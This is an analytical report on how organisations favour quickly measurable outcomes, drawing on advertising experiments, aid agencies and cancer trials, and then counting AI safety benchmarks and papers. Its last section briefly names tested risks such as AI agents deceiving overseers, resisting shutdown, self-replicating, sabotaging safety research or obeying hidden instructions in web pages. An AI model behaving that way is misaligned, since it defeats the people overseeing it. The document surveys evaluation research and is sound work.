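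| What the company wants to tell apart | d | People in both groups | Cost of the ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 25% return and no effect at all | $0.35 | 1.7 million | $0.1 million |
| A 25% return and breaking even | $0.07 | 41 million | $2.9 million |
| A 10% return and breaking even | $0.028 | 258 million | $18 million |

A company that planned to spend $140,000 to reach a million people would have to spend about 20 times as much to find out whether a 25% return was real, so it might sensibly decide not to run the test. The actual experiments had the same problem. The median retail experiment would have had to be 61 times larger to distinguish a 10% return from breaking even.

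Tests of AI's effects on users may be easier, because the required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. The ads in the example raised sales by 0.0047 standard deviations. If a chatbot raised loneliness by 0.05 standard deviations, still a small effect, the same formula gives a required sample of about 14,400 people. A test of that size is expensive compared with a benchmark, but a company with millions of users could run it.

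Advertisers usually count sales during the campaign and for one to four weeks afterwards, although later sales are just as valuable. Each extra week captures more of the campaign's effect but also adds chance variation. According to Lewis and Rao, another week makes the result clearer only if the effect in that week is more than about half the average weekly effect up to then.

Suppose a campaign raises sales by 5% in the first week, 2% in the second and 1% in the third. The total effect grows from 5 to 7 to 8, while the noise grows with the square root of the number of weeks. The ratio of effect to noise therefore falls from 5 to 4.95 to 4.6. An analyst who wanted the clearest result would stop after one week and miss three-eighths of the three-week effect.

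This is a reason to choose short tests even when everyone agrees that later effects matter, but it applies only to effects that fade. If a harm builds up, with effects of 1, 2 and 3 in successive weeks, the ratio rises from 1 to 2.1 to 3.5, and a longer study gives a clearer result as well as a more complete one. Emotional dependence on a chatbot could follow either pattern.

### Two different mistakes

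The donors had two accurate numbers and gave too much weight to the one that was easier to judge. eBay's click counts were also accurate, but they were a poor proxy for the sales that the ads caused. These mistakes need different corrections. Showing donors a second charity was enough to change what they did. Comparing click-through rates across eBay's ads would have made the ads on searches for its own name look even better, so eBay had to turn those ads off to learn that they did almost nothing.

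Funders and developers of AI evaluations could make either mistake. A funder would make one like the donors' by choosing a 500-question benchmark over a more valuable year-long study of users because the benchmark's output was easier to picture. A developer would repeat eBay's mistake by judging users' wellbeing from a chatbot's answers alone. Shifting money toward risks that develop slowly would correct the funder's mistake, but it would not help the developer if the new tests used equally poor proxies.

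Caviola and colleagues also told donors how many lives each charity saved, and they acknowledge that real donors usually lack this information. Their studies therefore concern evaluability, which is how easily someone can judge a number they already have. Measurability also depends on how hard it is to get the number. A funder of AI evaluations often has no comparable figure for a slow risk, and reviewing proposals side by side doesn't provide one.

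### From individual choices to large budgets

The donors were individuals making quick, mostly hypothetical choices about unnamed charities, based on two facts. An organization that gives away millions can hire specialists and question applicants. Reviewing proposals together is already a form of joint evaluation, but an organization that decides on each proposal as it arrives is more like the donors who saw a single charity. Neither donor study tested professional grantmakers or groups, so the size of the bias in their decisions is unknown.

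The advertising experiments measured how ads affected sales, not how companies divided their budgets. Poor measurement does not necessarily push every company in the same direction. Lewis and Rao found that similar companies in the same industry can differ more than fivefold in the share of revenue they spend on advertising. They suggest that very different beliefs about advertising survive because companies get so little feedback. Finding out whether companies shifted money toward what was easier to measure would require records of how their budgets changed.

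Rao and Simonov studied how organizations respond to better evidence, using five years of data on companies' bids for ads on Bing. The press reported eBay's results widely in March 2013. About 11% of companies in a similar position, with no regular competition for ads on their own names, then stopped buying those ads. Sudden pauses, which would indicate that companies were running their own experiments, did not increase, even though pausing a search ad requires no programming.

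Many companies could have estimated the effect of their ads from data they already had. Of 395 companies with little competition, 72% had changed their advertising sharply at least once, which made such an estimate possible. The size of the effect did not predict whether a company kept advertising.

Rao and Simonov suggest that marketing managers have little reason to test whether their ads work, because an experiment could show that their past spending was wasted or lead to a smaller budget. A chief financial officer would have more reason to want the answer. Lewis and Rao describe a similar problem, in which a media buyer whose bonus depends on what the boss believes about a campaign reports good estimates and withholds bad ones. Both explanations fit the principal-agent model, but neither paper has data on what managers said or knew. Companies that had never heard of the eBay study, or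 had nobody able to analyze their data, could have produced the same bidding records.

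## Spending records in advertising, foreign aid and drug research

If organizations favor what they can measure quickly, more of their spending should go to it. Records from advertising, foreign aid and drug research can show whether it does, which the donor and eBay experiments cannot. But budgets also change for reasons unrelated to measurement, so the records are harder to interpret.

### Brand building and sales activation

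Advertisers distinguish sales activation from brand building. Sales activation, also called performance marketing, targets the few people who are ready to buy now, for example with a search ad. Brand building reaches people long before they want to buy, so that they will later remember the company, consider it and perhaps pay more for its products. A company can count the clicks and orders from activation within days. Brand building affects sales over months or years, which makes its effects hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

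The best-known research on the balance between the two is by Les Binet and Peter Field, British advertising analysts. They examined case studies that agencies had entered for the effectiveness awards of the Institute of Practitioners in Advertising (IPA), a British trade body, and concluded that companies typically do best when they spend about 60% of the money on brand building and 40% on activation. Marketing-Interactive's *Small thinking, small profits* describes a talk in which Binet said that newer brands may need more activation at first, while mature ones usually need more brand building. He also said that most companies still spend too little on their brands.

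Award entries are a poor sample for comparing brand building with activation, because agencies enter the campaigns that went well. Suppose 100 companies spend mostly on brand building. Twenty of them gain $10 million each and 80 lose $2 million each, for an average gain of $0.4 million. Another 100 spend mostly on activation, and 60 gain $3 million each while 40 lose $1 million each, for an average gain of $1.4 million. If agencies enter only the profitable campaigns, brand building appears to earn more than three times as much as activation, although a typical company would do better with activation. The real bias could be smaller or run the other way, but the entries alone are not enough to measure it.

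Binet also argued, independently of the 60:40 rule, that managers who maximize return on investment may choose campaigns that are too small, because return on investment is a ratio. A $1 million campaign with a 50% return earns $500,000, while a $10 million campaign with a 20% return earns $2 million. Binet said that since the Covid pandemic the return on advertising had risen by 4%, while the total extra profit from it had fallen by 11% after inflation. Both changes would occur if managers pursued the ratio, but also if companies short of cash cut their least productive ads first. Binet was speaking at a Google event, and Google sells advertising, so it would benefit if companies followed his advice to spend more.

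### What marketers say about their budgets

Surveys regularly find that marketers favor performance marketing over brand building. In a 2024 survey by Nielsen, which sells audience measurement, 70% of marketers planned to do more performance marketing at the expense of brand building. Gartner's *Elevating Brand Awareness in the Age of Performance Marketing* (2025) reports that 54% of 404 marketing leaders prioritized performance marketing and 22% prioritized brand marketing. Gartner's analyst said this was partly because performance marketing offers concrete numbers and quick wins, while the benefits of a brand are harder to quantify and explain to colleagues.

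In another Gartner survey, 85% of marketing leaders agreed that investing in a brand improves business results. They may still have thought that activation works better, so this does not prove that they were acting against their own judgment. An earlier edition of The CMO Survey, run by Duke University's business school, provides more direct evidence. In its report *Marketing budget and job growth rebound*, marketers said they would ideally divide their branding budget equally between long-term brand building and short-term performance, but only 31.2% actually went to the long term. The difficulty of measuring brands may explain the gap, but the cause may instead have been a shortage of cash or an impatient boss.

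Marketers' superiors may well discourage them from spending more on brands. In February 2026, Gartner predicted that more than 40% of marketing chiefs who push for larger brand budgets will lose influence with other top executives. The CMO Survey's *Marketing Contracts Under Economic Pressure Despite Growing Value and AI Gains* (2026) asked marketers how they cope with growing pressure to prove the value of their work, and 71% of the 153 who answered said they focus on short-term impact over long-run gains.

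The same marketers nevertheless expected to spend 5.9% more on brand building over the next year. They expected their total marketing budget to grow by 7.6% and their digital marketing spending by 10.4%. If a company that spends 30% of its marketing budget on brand building followed those averages, it would spend more on brand building, but that spending would fall to 29.5% of the budget.

Not all the figures show a drift toward the short term. The CMO Survey's *Highlights and Insights Report* (2026) finds that marketers have spent about 68% of their time managing the present and 32% preparing for the future in every year since 2019. This imbalance may be a bias, but it has not grown. The figures also measure working time, which may not be divided the same way as spending.

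Gartner (2026) did find a large recent shift. Spending on customer loyalty and retention fell by 29% between 2024 and 2026, to less than 15% of media budgets, while awareness and conversion together rose to 62.6%. Awareness advertising is a form of brand building and conversion is close to activation, so the combined figure does not show whether brand building or activation gained. Gartner suggested that some companies may be favoring the channels easiest to measure and automate. Its reason was that the companies most advanced in using AI spend relatively more on loyalty, but those companies may differ in many other ways.

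All these surveys record what marketers say. Gartner also sells advice to marketing executives, and Nielsen would gain if more of those executives worried about measurement. The CMO Survey is non-commercial, but only 308 of the 2,111 marketing leaders contacted responded.

### How Adidas changed its mind

Adidas has said that it made the mistake Binet and Field warn about. In 2019 its global media director, Simon Peel, told an IPA conference that the company had invested too much in digital advertising. According to The Brandgym, a consultancy, Adidas had credited each sale to the last thing the shopper clicked. If a television ad made someone want a pair of shoes and that person later found them through a search ad, the search ad got all the credit. Digiday reports that Peel's team believed only performance ads drove online sales. At the time, Adidas was spending 23% of its advertising budget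 on brand advertising.

The company later built an econometric model, a statistical estimate of how different kinds of advertising and other influences affect total sales. Peel's interviewers recount in Marketing Architects' *Selling in Marketing Effectiveness with Simon Peel* that the model attributed 65% of sales to brand activity, and that Adidas began to move money back. The company's earlier measures had been quick but unreliable. At one point it used eight methods of assigning credit for sales, and all eight gave different answers, according to Marketing Architects' *Why do marketers chase quick wins?*

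The 65% figure also deserves caution. At eBay, a statistical analysis of past sales greatly overstated what search ads achieved, and a model of Adidas's sales could make the same error with brand ads if the company advertised its brand most when demand was already rising. In McIntyre (2019), *Adidas goes big on brand, shorter on short-termism*, Peel says only that the extra spending on the brand had "correlated with our growth". In an interview with WARC, a marketing research service, Peel praised Binet and Field for promoting long-term thinking, so Adidas is not an independent test of the 60:40 rule.

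Adidas had also given a different reason for going digital. Simon Atkins, its brand director for North America, wrote in *Empowered mobile consumers led Adidas to a cultural revolution* (2017) that the company had fallen behind customers who now spent much of their time on their phones. If Adidas went digital to reach those customers, it would have bought many of the same ads even if clicks had been hard to count. The last-click method probably made the shift larger and delayed its correction, but Adidas's statements do not show by how much.

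Digiday's *Topshop reassess its heavy emphasis on performance ads* reports a similar shift at Arcadia, the owner of the clothing chain Topshop. Arcadia went from an even split to 80% performance ads in five years, although 75% of its sales were still in physical stores. The record of this change is clear, but two retailers that later regretted their choices cannot show how common the mistake is, because companies that were happy with the same shift had less reason to talk about it at conferences.

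### Natsios on what aid agencies neglect

Andrew Natsios ran the US Agency for International Development (USAID) in the early 2000s. In *The Clash of the Counter-bureaucracy and Development* (Natsios, 2010), he argues that the easier an aid program is to measure, the less it transforms a country. The "counter-bureaucracy" consists of the auditors, budget officials and congressional committees that oversee USAID. Natsios argues that their demands for rapid, countable results push the agency toward delivering goods and services, such as vaccinations and bed nets, and away from building institutions and persuading governments to reform.

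The essay includes spending data, which the advertising surveys mostly lack. Health programs received about 6% of the US foreign aid budget in 1995 and nearly 30% in 2008. In 2009, programs for the rule of law and good governance received 8%, or 4% excluding Iraq and Afghanistan.

These shares are consistent with a measurability bias, but Natsios gives several other explanations. Health programs are popular with politicians and the press, and no lobby opposes them. Farm lobbies and environmental groups oppose agricultural aid, and governance programs threaten powerful people in the countries that receive them. Between 1995 and 2008, the United States also started large programs against HIV and malaria, which were killing millions of people. Health would probably have gained even if nobody at USAID had cared about measurement. Other programs did not necessarily lose money, since Natsios notes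 that spending more than doubled after September 2001.

The claim about transformation is harder to test, because Natsios defines development as the building of institutions. Under that definition, a vaccination campaign is not transformational however many children it saves. One of the essay's own examples shows that building an institution can produce results that are slow but still measurable. When USAID planned a network of health clinics in Afghanistan in late 2001, its health staff told Natsios that measurable results would take at least six or seven years. USAID invested heavily despite strong pressure for quick results. By 2008 the death rate among children under five, which the program was meant to reduce, had fallen by 26%, though not all of the fall can be credited to the clinics, since the Taliban government had also been overthrown.

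### Where field judgment beat control by targets

*Navigation by Judgment* (Honig, 2014) tests one part of the argument more systematically. Honig collected evaluations of more than 14,000 projects by nine aid agencies and asked when an agency does better by leaving decisions to its field staff than by setting numerical targets in advance and managing toward them.

By 2006, Liberia's health ministry had not produced a financial statement in more than a decade. The health minister asked USAID to help set up an office of financial management. USAID declined, but Britain's aid agency, DFID, agreed to help. Before any performance data existed, DFID's local staff judged that the office had the wrong people and arranged to replace them. Honig reports that the office went on to thrive. In South Africa, DFID placed advisers in city governments and let them decide over time what help to give. USAID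 considered doing the same but at first mostly ran training sessions, partly because it could count sessions and participants.

Honig knew that such stories might be unrepresentative, since aid workers may remember rules that got in their way better than rules that prevented a mistake. He therefore used the larger data set to compare the agencies' own ratings of their projects, on a six-point scale, across more and less fragile states. He measured each agency's autonomy with expert surveys and the agency's answers to questions about how it worked with recipient governments.

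For agencies with a lot of autonomy, ratings differed by only about 0.05 points between countries one standard deviation above and below average fragility. For agencies with little autonomy, the difference was more than ten times as large. The effect was concentrated in work whose results an outsider can't easily check, such as training a ministry's staff, and was much weaker for work such as road construction, where a target can specify most of what the agency wants.

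This fits the two-task model well, and Honig gives much the same explanation in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. When the targets cover nearly everything that matters, as they do when the project is a road, staff have little unmeasured work to drop.

Field judgment is not always better. The ratings show how an agency's results change with circumstances, but not whether autonomy helps on average. An agency that scored 4.5 in stable countries and 4.0 in fragile ones could still outperform one that scored 3.9 everywhere. Honig's separate case studies suggest that autonomy helps in most settings but may do harm in the most predictable places and on the most measurable tasks. His later book includes eight of these cases, four from each of the two agencies, according to Oxfam's *Book Review*.

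The ratings could also be misleading if low-autonomy agencies judge their projects against fixed targets that unexpected events make unreachable more often in fragile states. Those agencies' ratings would then fall there even if their work was as good as anyone else's. The 14,000 projects also provide less independent evidence about autonomy than their number suggests, because they come from only nine agencies, which differ in much besides autonomy.

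Honig's study also concerns how agencies manage the projects they have chosen, while Natsios's claim is about which projects they choose. An agency could use targets to run its road projects well and still build too many roads because roads are easy to count.

### What measurement has done for health

Supporters of measurement can reply that aid agencies moved into health because they had learned what works there. *Results Measurement and the Case for Aid* (Center for Global Development, 2017) explains that health is especially suitable because vaccines and HIV drugs have predictable effects on each patient and become much cheaper at scale, and because economists can estimate what longer and healthier lives add to an economy. Here the measured result is close to the result that matters, so funding what measures well will save many lives. Natsios accepts part of this, noting that the American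 malaria program substantially reduced the disease in the countries where it operated.

The 2017 essay gives several reasons why measured results are harder to link to lasting ones in projects to reform courts, markets and government services. The important effects appear after the project has ended, some have no obvious objective measure, and a project that adapts along the way may end up pursuing different results from those it planned. Many organizations also contribute to a reform, which makes it hard to tell who caused it. To measure such effects, the essay recommends building surveys of institutions and markets into projects from the start.

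A later essay, the Center for Global Development's *Cost-Effectiveness is Not Enough. Aid Must Be Transformational*, credits randomized trials with improving millions of lives but argues that the field has favored whatever is easiest to measure. Its evidence comes from a registry of more than 10,000 economic experiments, about 3,000 of them marked completed. Of the completed trials in poorer countries over the past decade, only about a third tested outcomes directly tied to economic growth, such as profits, investment or employment.

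The count covers research rather than aid spending, and it classified the trials by keyword. A third might even be too many. As the essay itself notes, economic growth depends on changes across a whole economy that researchers can hardly randomize, so it makes sense to study much of it by other methods. Showing that growth is neglected would also require looking at those other studies and having some idea of how much research growth deserves.

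### Cancer drugs and the length of trials

Drug research offers a better test, because researchers can estimate how long a study would take even if nobody has run it. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) uses such estimates to examine whether companies neglect cancer treatments that take a long time to test.

To sell a cancer drug in the United States, a company usually has to show that the drug helps patients live longer. A trial can show this quickly if most patients die within a year or two, but if most survive for a decade, researchers have to wait much longer for enough deaths to compare. Budish and colleagues describe two prostate cancer trials with results published in 2011. A private company funded one, which enrolled patients whose cancer had spread to distant parts of the body, followed them for a median of about 13 months and took three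 years in all. The US government's National Cancer Institute funded the other, which enrolled patients with early, localized cancer, followed them for a median of nine years and took 18 years.

Companies have a particular reason to avoid the longer trial. A patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies usually file before trials begin, so each year of testing uses up a year of protected sales. Society also prefers to get a drug sooner, but it continues to benefit after the patent expires.

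In the paper's model, t is the number of years between the patent and the first sale, and δ is the fraction of a drug's value that remains from one year to the next, after allowing for the usual preference for earlier benefits and for the chance that a better drug replaces it. If the drug succeeds, its discounted useful life is δᵗ/(1 − δ) years, of which the company has a monopoly for (δᵗ − δ²⁰)/(1 − δ) years. A company that is more impatient than society multiplies δ by η, which is less than 1. The table shows the results when δ and η are both 0.95.

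| Discounted years | 3 years to first sale | 18 years to first sale |
|---|---|---|
| Useful life of the drug, for society | 17.1 | 7.9 |
| Monopoly, for a company as patient as society | 10.0 | 0.8 |
| Monopoly, for an impatient company | 6.2 | 0.3 |

In the model, the slower drug is worth 54% less to society per year of benefit, so society too should sometimes choose the quicker one. But the value of the company's monopoly falls by 92% even if the company is as patient as society, and by 95% if it is less patient. Some preference for speed is therefore reasonable, but the company's preference is stronger than society's interests justify.

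**There are fewer trials for patients who live longer.** Budish and colleagues combined a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with patient survival records. They divided patients into 201 groups by cancer type and how far the cancer had spread, and used each group's five-year survival rate to predict how long its trials would take.

| Patients | Five-year survival | Trials |
|---|---|---|
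| Cancer has returned after treatment | Usually poor | 17,679 |
| Cancer has spread to distant parts of the body | About 10% | 11,923 |
| Cancer has spread nearby | About 50% | 10,404 |
| Cancer has not spread | About 70% | 6,083 |
| People without cancer (prevention) | Not applicable | About 500 |

Across the 201 groups, those with a survival rate 10 percentage points higher had 8.7% fewer trials on average. The relationship held after accounting for the number of patients, and in comparisons between stages of the same cancer. But scientists may have had fewer promising ideas for treating early cancers, or patients with early cancers may have needed new drugs less.

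To test those explanations, Budish and colleagues studied leukemias and lymphomas. For these blood cancers, regulators accept blood cell counts and related measures as surrogates for survival, so a trial can finish early even if patients live for many years. In their data, 92% of blood cancer drugs won approval on the basis of a surrogate, compared with 53% of drugs for other cancers.

The shortage disappeared for blood cancers, as it should if long trials discouraged investment. A survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with about 11% more trials for blood cancers, but about 11% fewer for other cancers. At a given survival rate, blood cancers had about twice as many trials overall as other cancers.

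At very low survival rates, blood cancers and other cancers had similar numbers of trials. A surrogate saves little time there, because a trial that waits for deaths is already short. If blood cancers had more trials overall just because they are easier to study, they should also have had more at these survival rates. They might be easier to study only when patients live longer, which could still explain the result, but that would be a more specific coincidence.

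**Private and public trials.** Any sensible investor should prefer a quicker route to approval, so the blood cancer result does not prove that companies are too reluctant to wait. Budish and colleagues compared companies with public funders. For each 10-point rise in survival, publicly funded trials fell by about 8.6% and private trials by about 13%. Essentially all of the roughly 120 trials that lasted longer than 20 years and had a known funder were publicly funded.

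About a third of the decline in private trials is excessive if public funders weigh delay correctly, but that is a big assumption. The comparison exaggerates the companies' bias if public funders deliberately take on the long trials that companies avoid, and understates it if public funders mostly test new uses for drugs that companies have already developed. The registry also didn't list the funder for about half the trials.

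Preventive drugs fit the same pattern. Regulators had approved six drugs for preventing cancer, and all six either relied on a surrogate endpoint or had trials funded mainly with public money.

Budish and colleagues estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because trials take longer for cancers other than blood cancers. At $100,000 per year of life, the loss is worth $89 billion, with a 95% confidence interval from $7 billion to $172 billion. The estimate includes everything patients would have gained from faster trials, even gains that a perfectly patient investor would have missed, so it does not measure the companies' bias.

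A 2018 study, *Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs*, says that its data contradict these findings. Companies in its sample mainly sponsored trials for breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer, three of which have relatively long survival times. But these four cancers are also among the most common, so their treatments have large markets. Budish and colleagues accounted for the number of patients, and their result also holds within a single type of cancer, where the 2018 study's objection is weak.

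More recent trials still concentrate on advanced disease. *Randomized Controlled Trials in Lung, Gastrointestinal, and Breast Cancers* found that two-thirds of the trials it reviewed enrolled patients whose treatment was not expected to cure them, and that industry funded three-quarters of the trials. The review does not adjust for need or scientific opportunity, so it does not show why the imbalance persists.

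### Delay and difficulty of measurement

Survival is one of the clearest outcomes in medicine, because doctors rarely disagree about whether a patient has died, and the same measure works for early and late cancers. The companies in this study avoided survival outcomes that took a long time to arrive. The study is therefore mainly evidence that companies prefer outcomes they can measure quickly, rather than outcomes that are easy to recognize.

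The drug research evidence does not completely separate speed from other factors. Long trials also cost more, and surrogate endpoints can be easier to measure as well as faster, as *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* points out. For example, a blood count may detect a drug's effect in fewer patients than a comparison of deaths would require. Even so, the patent gives companies a reason to avoid waiting that is unrelated to whether the eventual result is clear.

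Marketers and aid workers face delay and ambiguity at the same time. The value of a brand or a better finance ministry takes years to appear and is hard to recognize when it does. It is unclear from Adidas's history whether the company would still have preferred clicks if it had been able to learn the full effect of a brand campaign with certainty after five years. Honig comes closest to separating delay from ambiguity, because the comparison between roads and training ministry staff is mainly about whether outsiders can verify the result. Targets work relatively well for roads, even though a road can take years to build.

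### Which evidence best isolates the cause

The cancer study is the strongest of the three. Regulators accepted surrogate endpoints for reasons that had little to do with how much companies wanted to invest, and this shortened trials for only some cancers. Comparing companies with public funders gives some idea of how much of the companies' preference for speed was excessive.

Honig's study compares each agency with itself across countries and kinds of work, which removes some of the differences between agencies. However, the agencies graded their own projects, and their levels of autonomy were not set by experiment. The study is good evidence that control by targets works worse when results are hard to check, but weak evidence about how agencies divide their budgets. Natsios's budget figures address that division directly, but they include no comparison that could separate the effect of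 measurement from the effects of politics or need.

The advertising evidence is the weakest of the three, although it documents a shift toward measurable spending more directly than the evidence from foreign aid or drug research. The surveys and company histories have no comparison group in which measurement stayed difficult while everything else changed in the same way. They make a bias toward what is measurable plausible for some companies but don't establish its size.

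For AI evaluations, the best-supported concern is therefore that companies will neglect slow studies. An AI company isn't limited by a 20-year patent term, but it may replace a model within a year, and a two-year study of that model's users would then finish too late to affect its release. The company could still apply the results to later models, much as society continues to benefit from a drug after its patent expires. Like the drug company, though, it might give those later benefits too little weight. If so, public funding would matter most for the slowest studies, including those that would eventually produce clear results.

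## Counts of AI safety benchmarks, papers and company reports

There are no spending records for AI evaluations as detailed as those for foreign aid. Researchers have instead counted published benchmarks, test questions and papers, and the reports that developers release with new models. The counts consistently show that most published tests check for familiar problems in short exchanges. The findings are less consistent about which long-term risks evaluators neglect, partly because most studies covered only one or two of those risks.

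### Safety benchmarks

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They searched the main AI conferences and a preprint server for papers whose title or abstract contained the word "benchmark" and a term such as "safety", "bias" or "red teaming". They then coded the benchmarks by hand, according to whether testers are aware of a risk and whether they understand it:

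- 170 benchmarks (81%) test for a known risk in a predetermined way, for example with a fixed set of prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards.
- 33 deal with risks that researchers anticipate but do not fully understand. Some of them search for new ways to get past the safeguards.
- 5 test for problems that machine learning researchers know well but safety testers usually ignore, such as a model doing worse on data unlike its training data.
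- 2 look for behavior that nobody had foreseen. In one, researchers had language models write new tests, and in the other they let several AI agents interact.

Yu and colleagues also found that 68% of the benchmarks use a single exchange with the model and that 79% rely mainly on a pass-or-fail rate. A test that sends one prompt and scores one reply cannot detect harm that builds up over many conversations, or a mistake an agent makes in its tenth hour of work. Yu and colleagues describe the usual prompts as "optimized for ease of measurement", but they did not ask the benchmarks' developers why they chose those prompts.

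Whether a risk is known or unforeseen is separate from whether it is short-term or long-term. A fixed test of whether a model deceives its overseers would count as a test for a known risk, even though people worry about deception mainly in more capable systems. Looking for new ways to make a chatbot produce insults would count as testing for unforeseen risks, although the harm is immediate. 89% of the benchmarks test models on predefined, fixed data, so they are unlikely to reveal unforeseen risks. People look for those by red-teaming, but the literature search would have found red-teaming papers only if they also mentioned a benchmark.

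The main weakness is the sample. Yu and colleagues stopped adding benchmarks once new batches showed no new patterns. This is a good way to find every kind of benchmark, but it does not make the percentages representative unless the batches were random. Yu and colleagues advise readers to treat the exact counts as indicative.

An earlier review, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, examined more than 200 evaluations and reported similar problems. Several ethical and social risks had no evaluations, and most evaluations tested the model alone instead of its use in context. The gaps have evidently lasted, but the two reviews used different samples and categories, so comparing them cannot show whether the gaps grew.

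Tests of AI agents are newer. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogs 40 benchmarks and compares them with a list of ten kinds of risk. One of these, autonomy and control, includes deceiving overseers, self-replication and resistance to shutdown. The benchmarks cover the list broadly, but they disproportionately test for threats from outside the agent, such as malicious instructions hidden in a web page, and test less for dangers that arise from the agent's own goals. One reason may be that outside threats are easier to test, since a tester can write a hidden instruction in minutes and check whether the agent obeys it. Another may be that such attacks are a more immediate problem for companies that use agents.

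Li and colleagues warn that counting the benchmarks for a risk often overstates how deeply testers have examined it. They also ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks and compared the resulting safety rankings. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when all the rankings are identical, was 0.10. Four random rankings would average 0.25. The benchmarks covered three different kinds of risk, and a model may handle one well and another badly, so the low agreement does not prove that any of the benchmarks is bad. But it does mean that a good result on hidden instructions cannot replace a test of the agent's goals, however many benchmarks for hidden instructions exist.

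### Zero questions on evading oversight

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the capabilities and tendencies that the EU's code of practice tells developers of the most advanced models to consider. It found no questions on evading human oversight, on self-replication or self-improvement, or on automating AI research. Only 844 questions, or 0.4%, related to loss of control. Of these, 813 concerned "misalignment with human intent", and most of those tested knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams.

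The questions came from six benchmarks. MMLU, a collection of questions on 57 academic and professional subjects, supplied 59%, and BBQ, a test of social bias, supplied another 30%. The other four test common sense, difficult reasoning, expert knowledge and whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. Prandi and colleagues drew five of the six from the public reports of five leading developers. They left out coding benchmarks because they considered them less relevant to safety, although a model's ability to write software is some evidence of whether it could automate AI research. They also left out SecureBio, which both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported using, and then found only 17 questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats in the six benchmarks.

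The zero therefore means only that six mostly general benchmarks contain no questions on these subjects. Some organizations do test for them. UK AISI's simulations, for example, check whether a model will sabotage safety research, and METR and Apollo Research also test for dangerous capabilities and behavior. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies commission such tests, but reply that confidential testing is not part of a standardized system of public accountability. That is a good argument about what regulators and the public can check, but a poor basis for estimating how much effort goes into testing for loss of control. A question-and-answer benchmark also wouldn't be a sensible test of self-replication; a tester would instead give the model access to a computer and see what it did.

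Prandi and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the questions, and compared its labels with human experts' labels on a sample of 597. Agreement was good (Cohen's kappa was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). But this check is weak for rare subjects. If only 17 questions in 194,955 concern weapons of mass destruction, a sample of 597 would probably contain none, and the experts could not have noticed whether the model tended to miss them.

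The large counts, like the zeros, need to be interpreted carefully. The model labeled 104,640 questions as tests of hallucination, the tendency to present false information as fact. Most were ordinary MMLU questions, which count because a wrong answer is a false statement. Prandi and colleagues then treated hallucination as a component of harmful manipulation, which gave that risk a coverage of 88%. Only 642 questions directly tested manipulation, persuasion or deception. The 851 questions on "long-horizon planning" are single questions that call for planning or strategy, and none requires hours of work.

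### Research papers

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences for research on two delayed effects: addiction to AI systems and deskilling, the gradual loss of abilities that people stop practicing. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 concerned AI safety, but only 10 concerned threats to cognition or mental health. Two were about addiction and none was about deskilling.

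The researchers also searched the technical documents that the developers of seven model families, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, published between 2022 and 2025. A topic counted if the developer discussed it, tested for it or intended to reduce it. Even by this broad standard, the developers paid little attention to addiction and deskilling.

The conference count probably understates research on these effects, because keyword searches miss papers that use other terms and researchers who study people often publish elsewhere. For example, Chalkidis and Søgaard cite a medical journal study of whether doctors lose skill after working with AI. The figure of 10 is good evidence that the technical AI community neglects the subject, but weaker evidence that science as a whole does.

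They write that the field has focused on other areas "at the expense of" deskilling and addiction, but the tiny share of papers on these two subjects does not show that others displaced them.

Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five causes: regulation, commercial incentives, the "tangibility" of a threat, a preference for easy problems, and the AI industry's influence over academic research. They say the list is based heavily on their own perception. A threat is tangible if a tester can readily identify it. Violent content is usually visible in a single response, while dependence may become apparent only over many conversations.

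In Chalkidis and Søgaard's results, tangibility may well help to explain why cognition and mental health came last, but it does not explain the order of the other areas. Discrimination and the accuracy of information were the two leading areas, followed by the misuse of AI by malicious people. Harmful content came fourth, although it should be among the easiest areas to study. Chalkidis and Søgaard consider inaccurate information harder to identify, because it can take elaborate fact-checking, and they attribute the area's popularity to companies' need for users to trust their products.

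A second count of papers, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), compares companies with universities. It started with 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. It used keywords and OpenAI's language models to select 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, and then a model to assign each one to one of eight topics.

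Company research increasingly concentrated on testing and on alignment, or training a model to behave as people intend. Most of the testing took place before release. Strauss and colleagues had two language models sort the testing papers, and only about 15% to 35% dealt substantively with systems already in use. Papers on high-risk uses and problems after release, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, made up 4% of the companies' output and 6% of the universities'. Strauss and colleagues counted 6 company papers and 16 university papers on AI's behavioral risks, such as flattery and persuasion, after dividing the credit for joint work, and none covered addiction or relationships with chatbots.

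That zero may also depend on the choice of search terms. The terms for behavioral risks include "addictive" and "persuasion" but not "dependence", "companion" or "loneliness". In March 2025, the last month of the period, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI released a study of emotional dependence that followed nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users for four weeks. MIT and OpenAI are both in the sample, yet the count apparently leaves this study out.

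The topic labels are also broad. Strauss and colleagues' alignment category includes work on deception and power-seeking, but also work on making a model functional and helpful. A rise in alignment papers could therefore come from research on dangerous future systems, ordinary product development, or both.

### What developers report

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, studied the reports that accompanied 186 models, along with 248 sources published after release, most of them by outsiders. They scored each report on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A score of 0 means the report contained no evaluation of the subject, and 3 means it gave enough detail for a reader to understand the evaluation.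 Developers averaged 0.77 and outside evaluators averaged 2.64.

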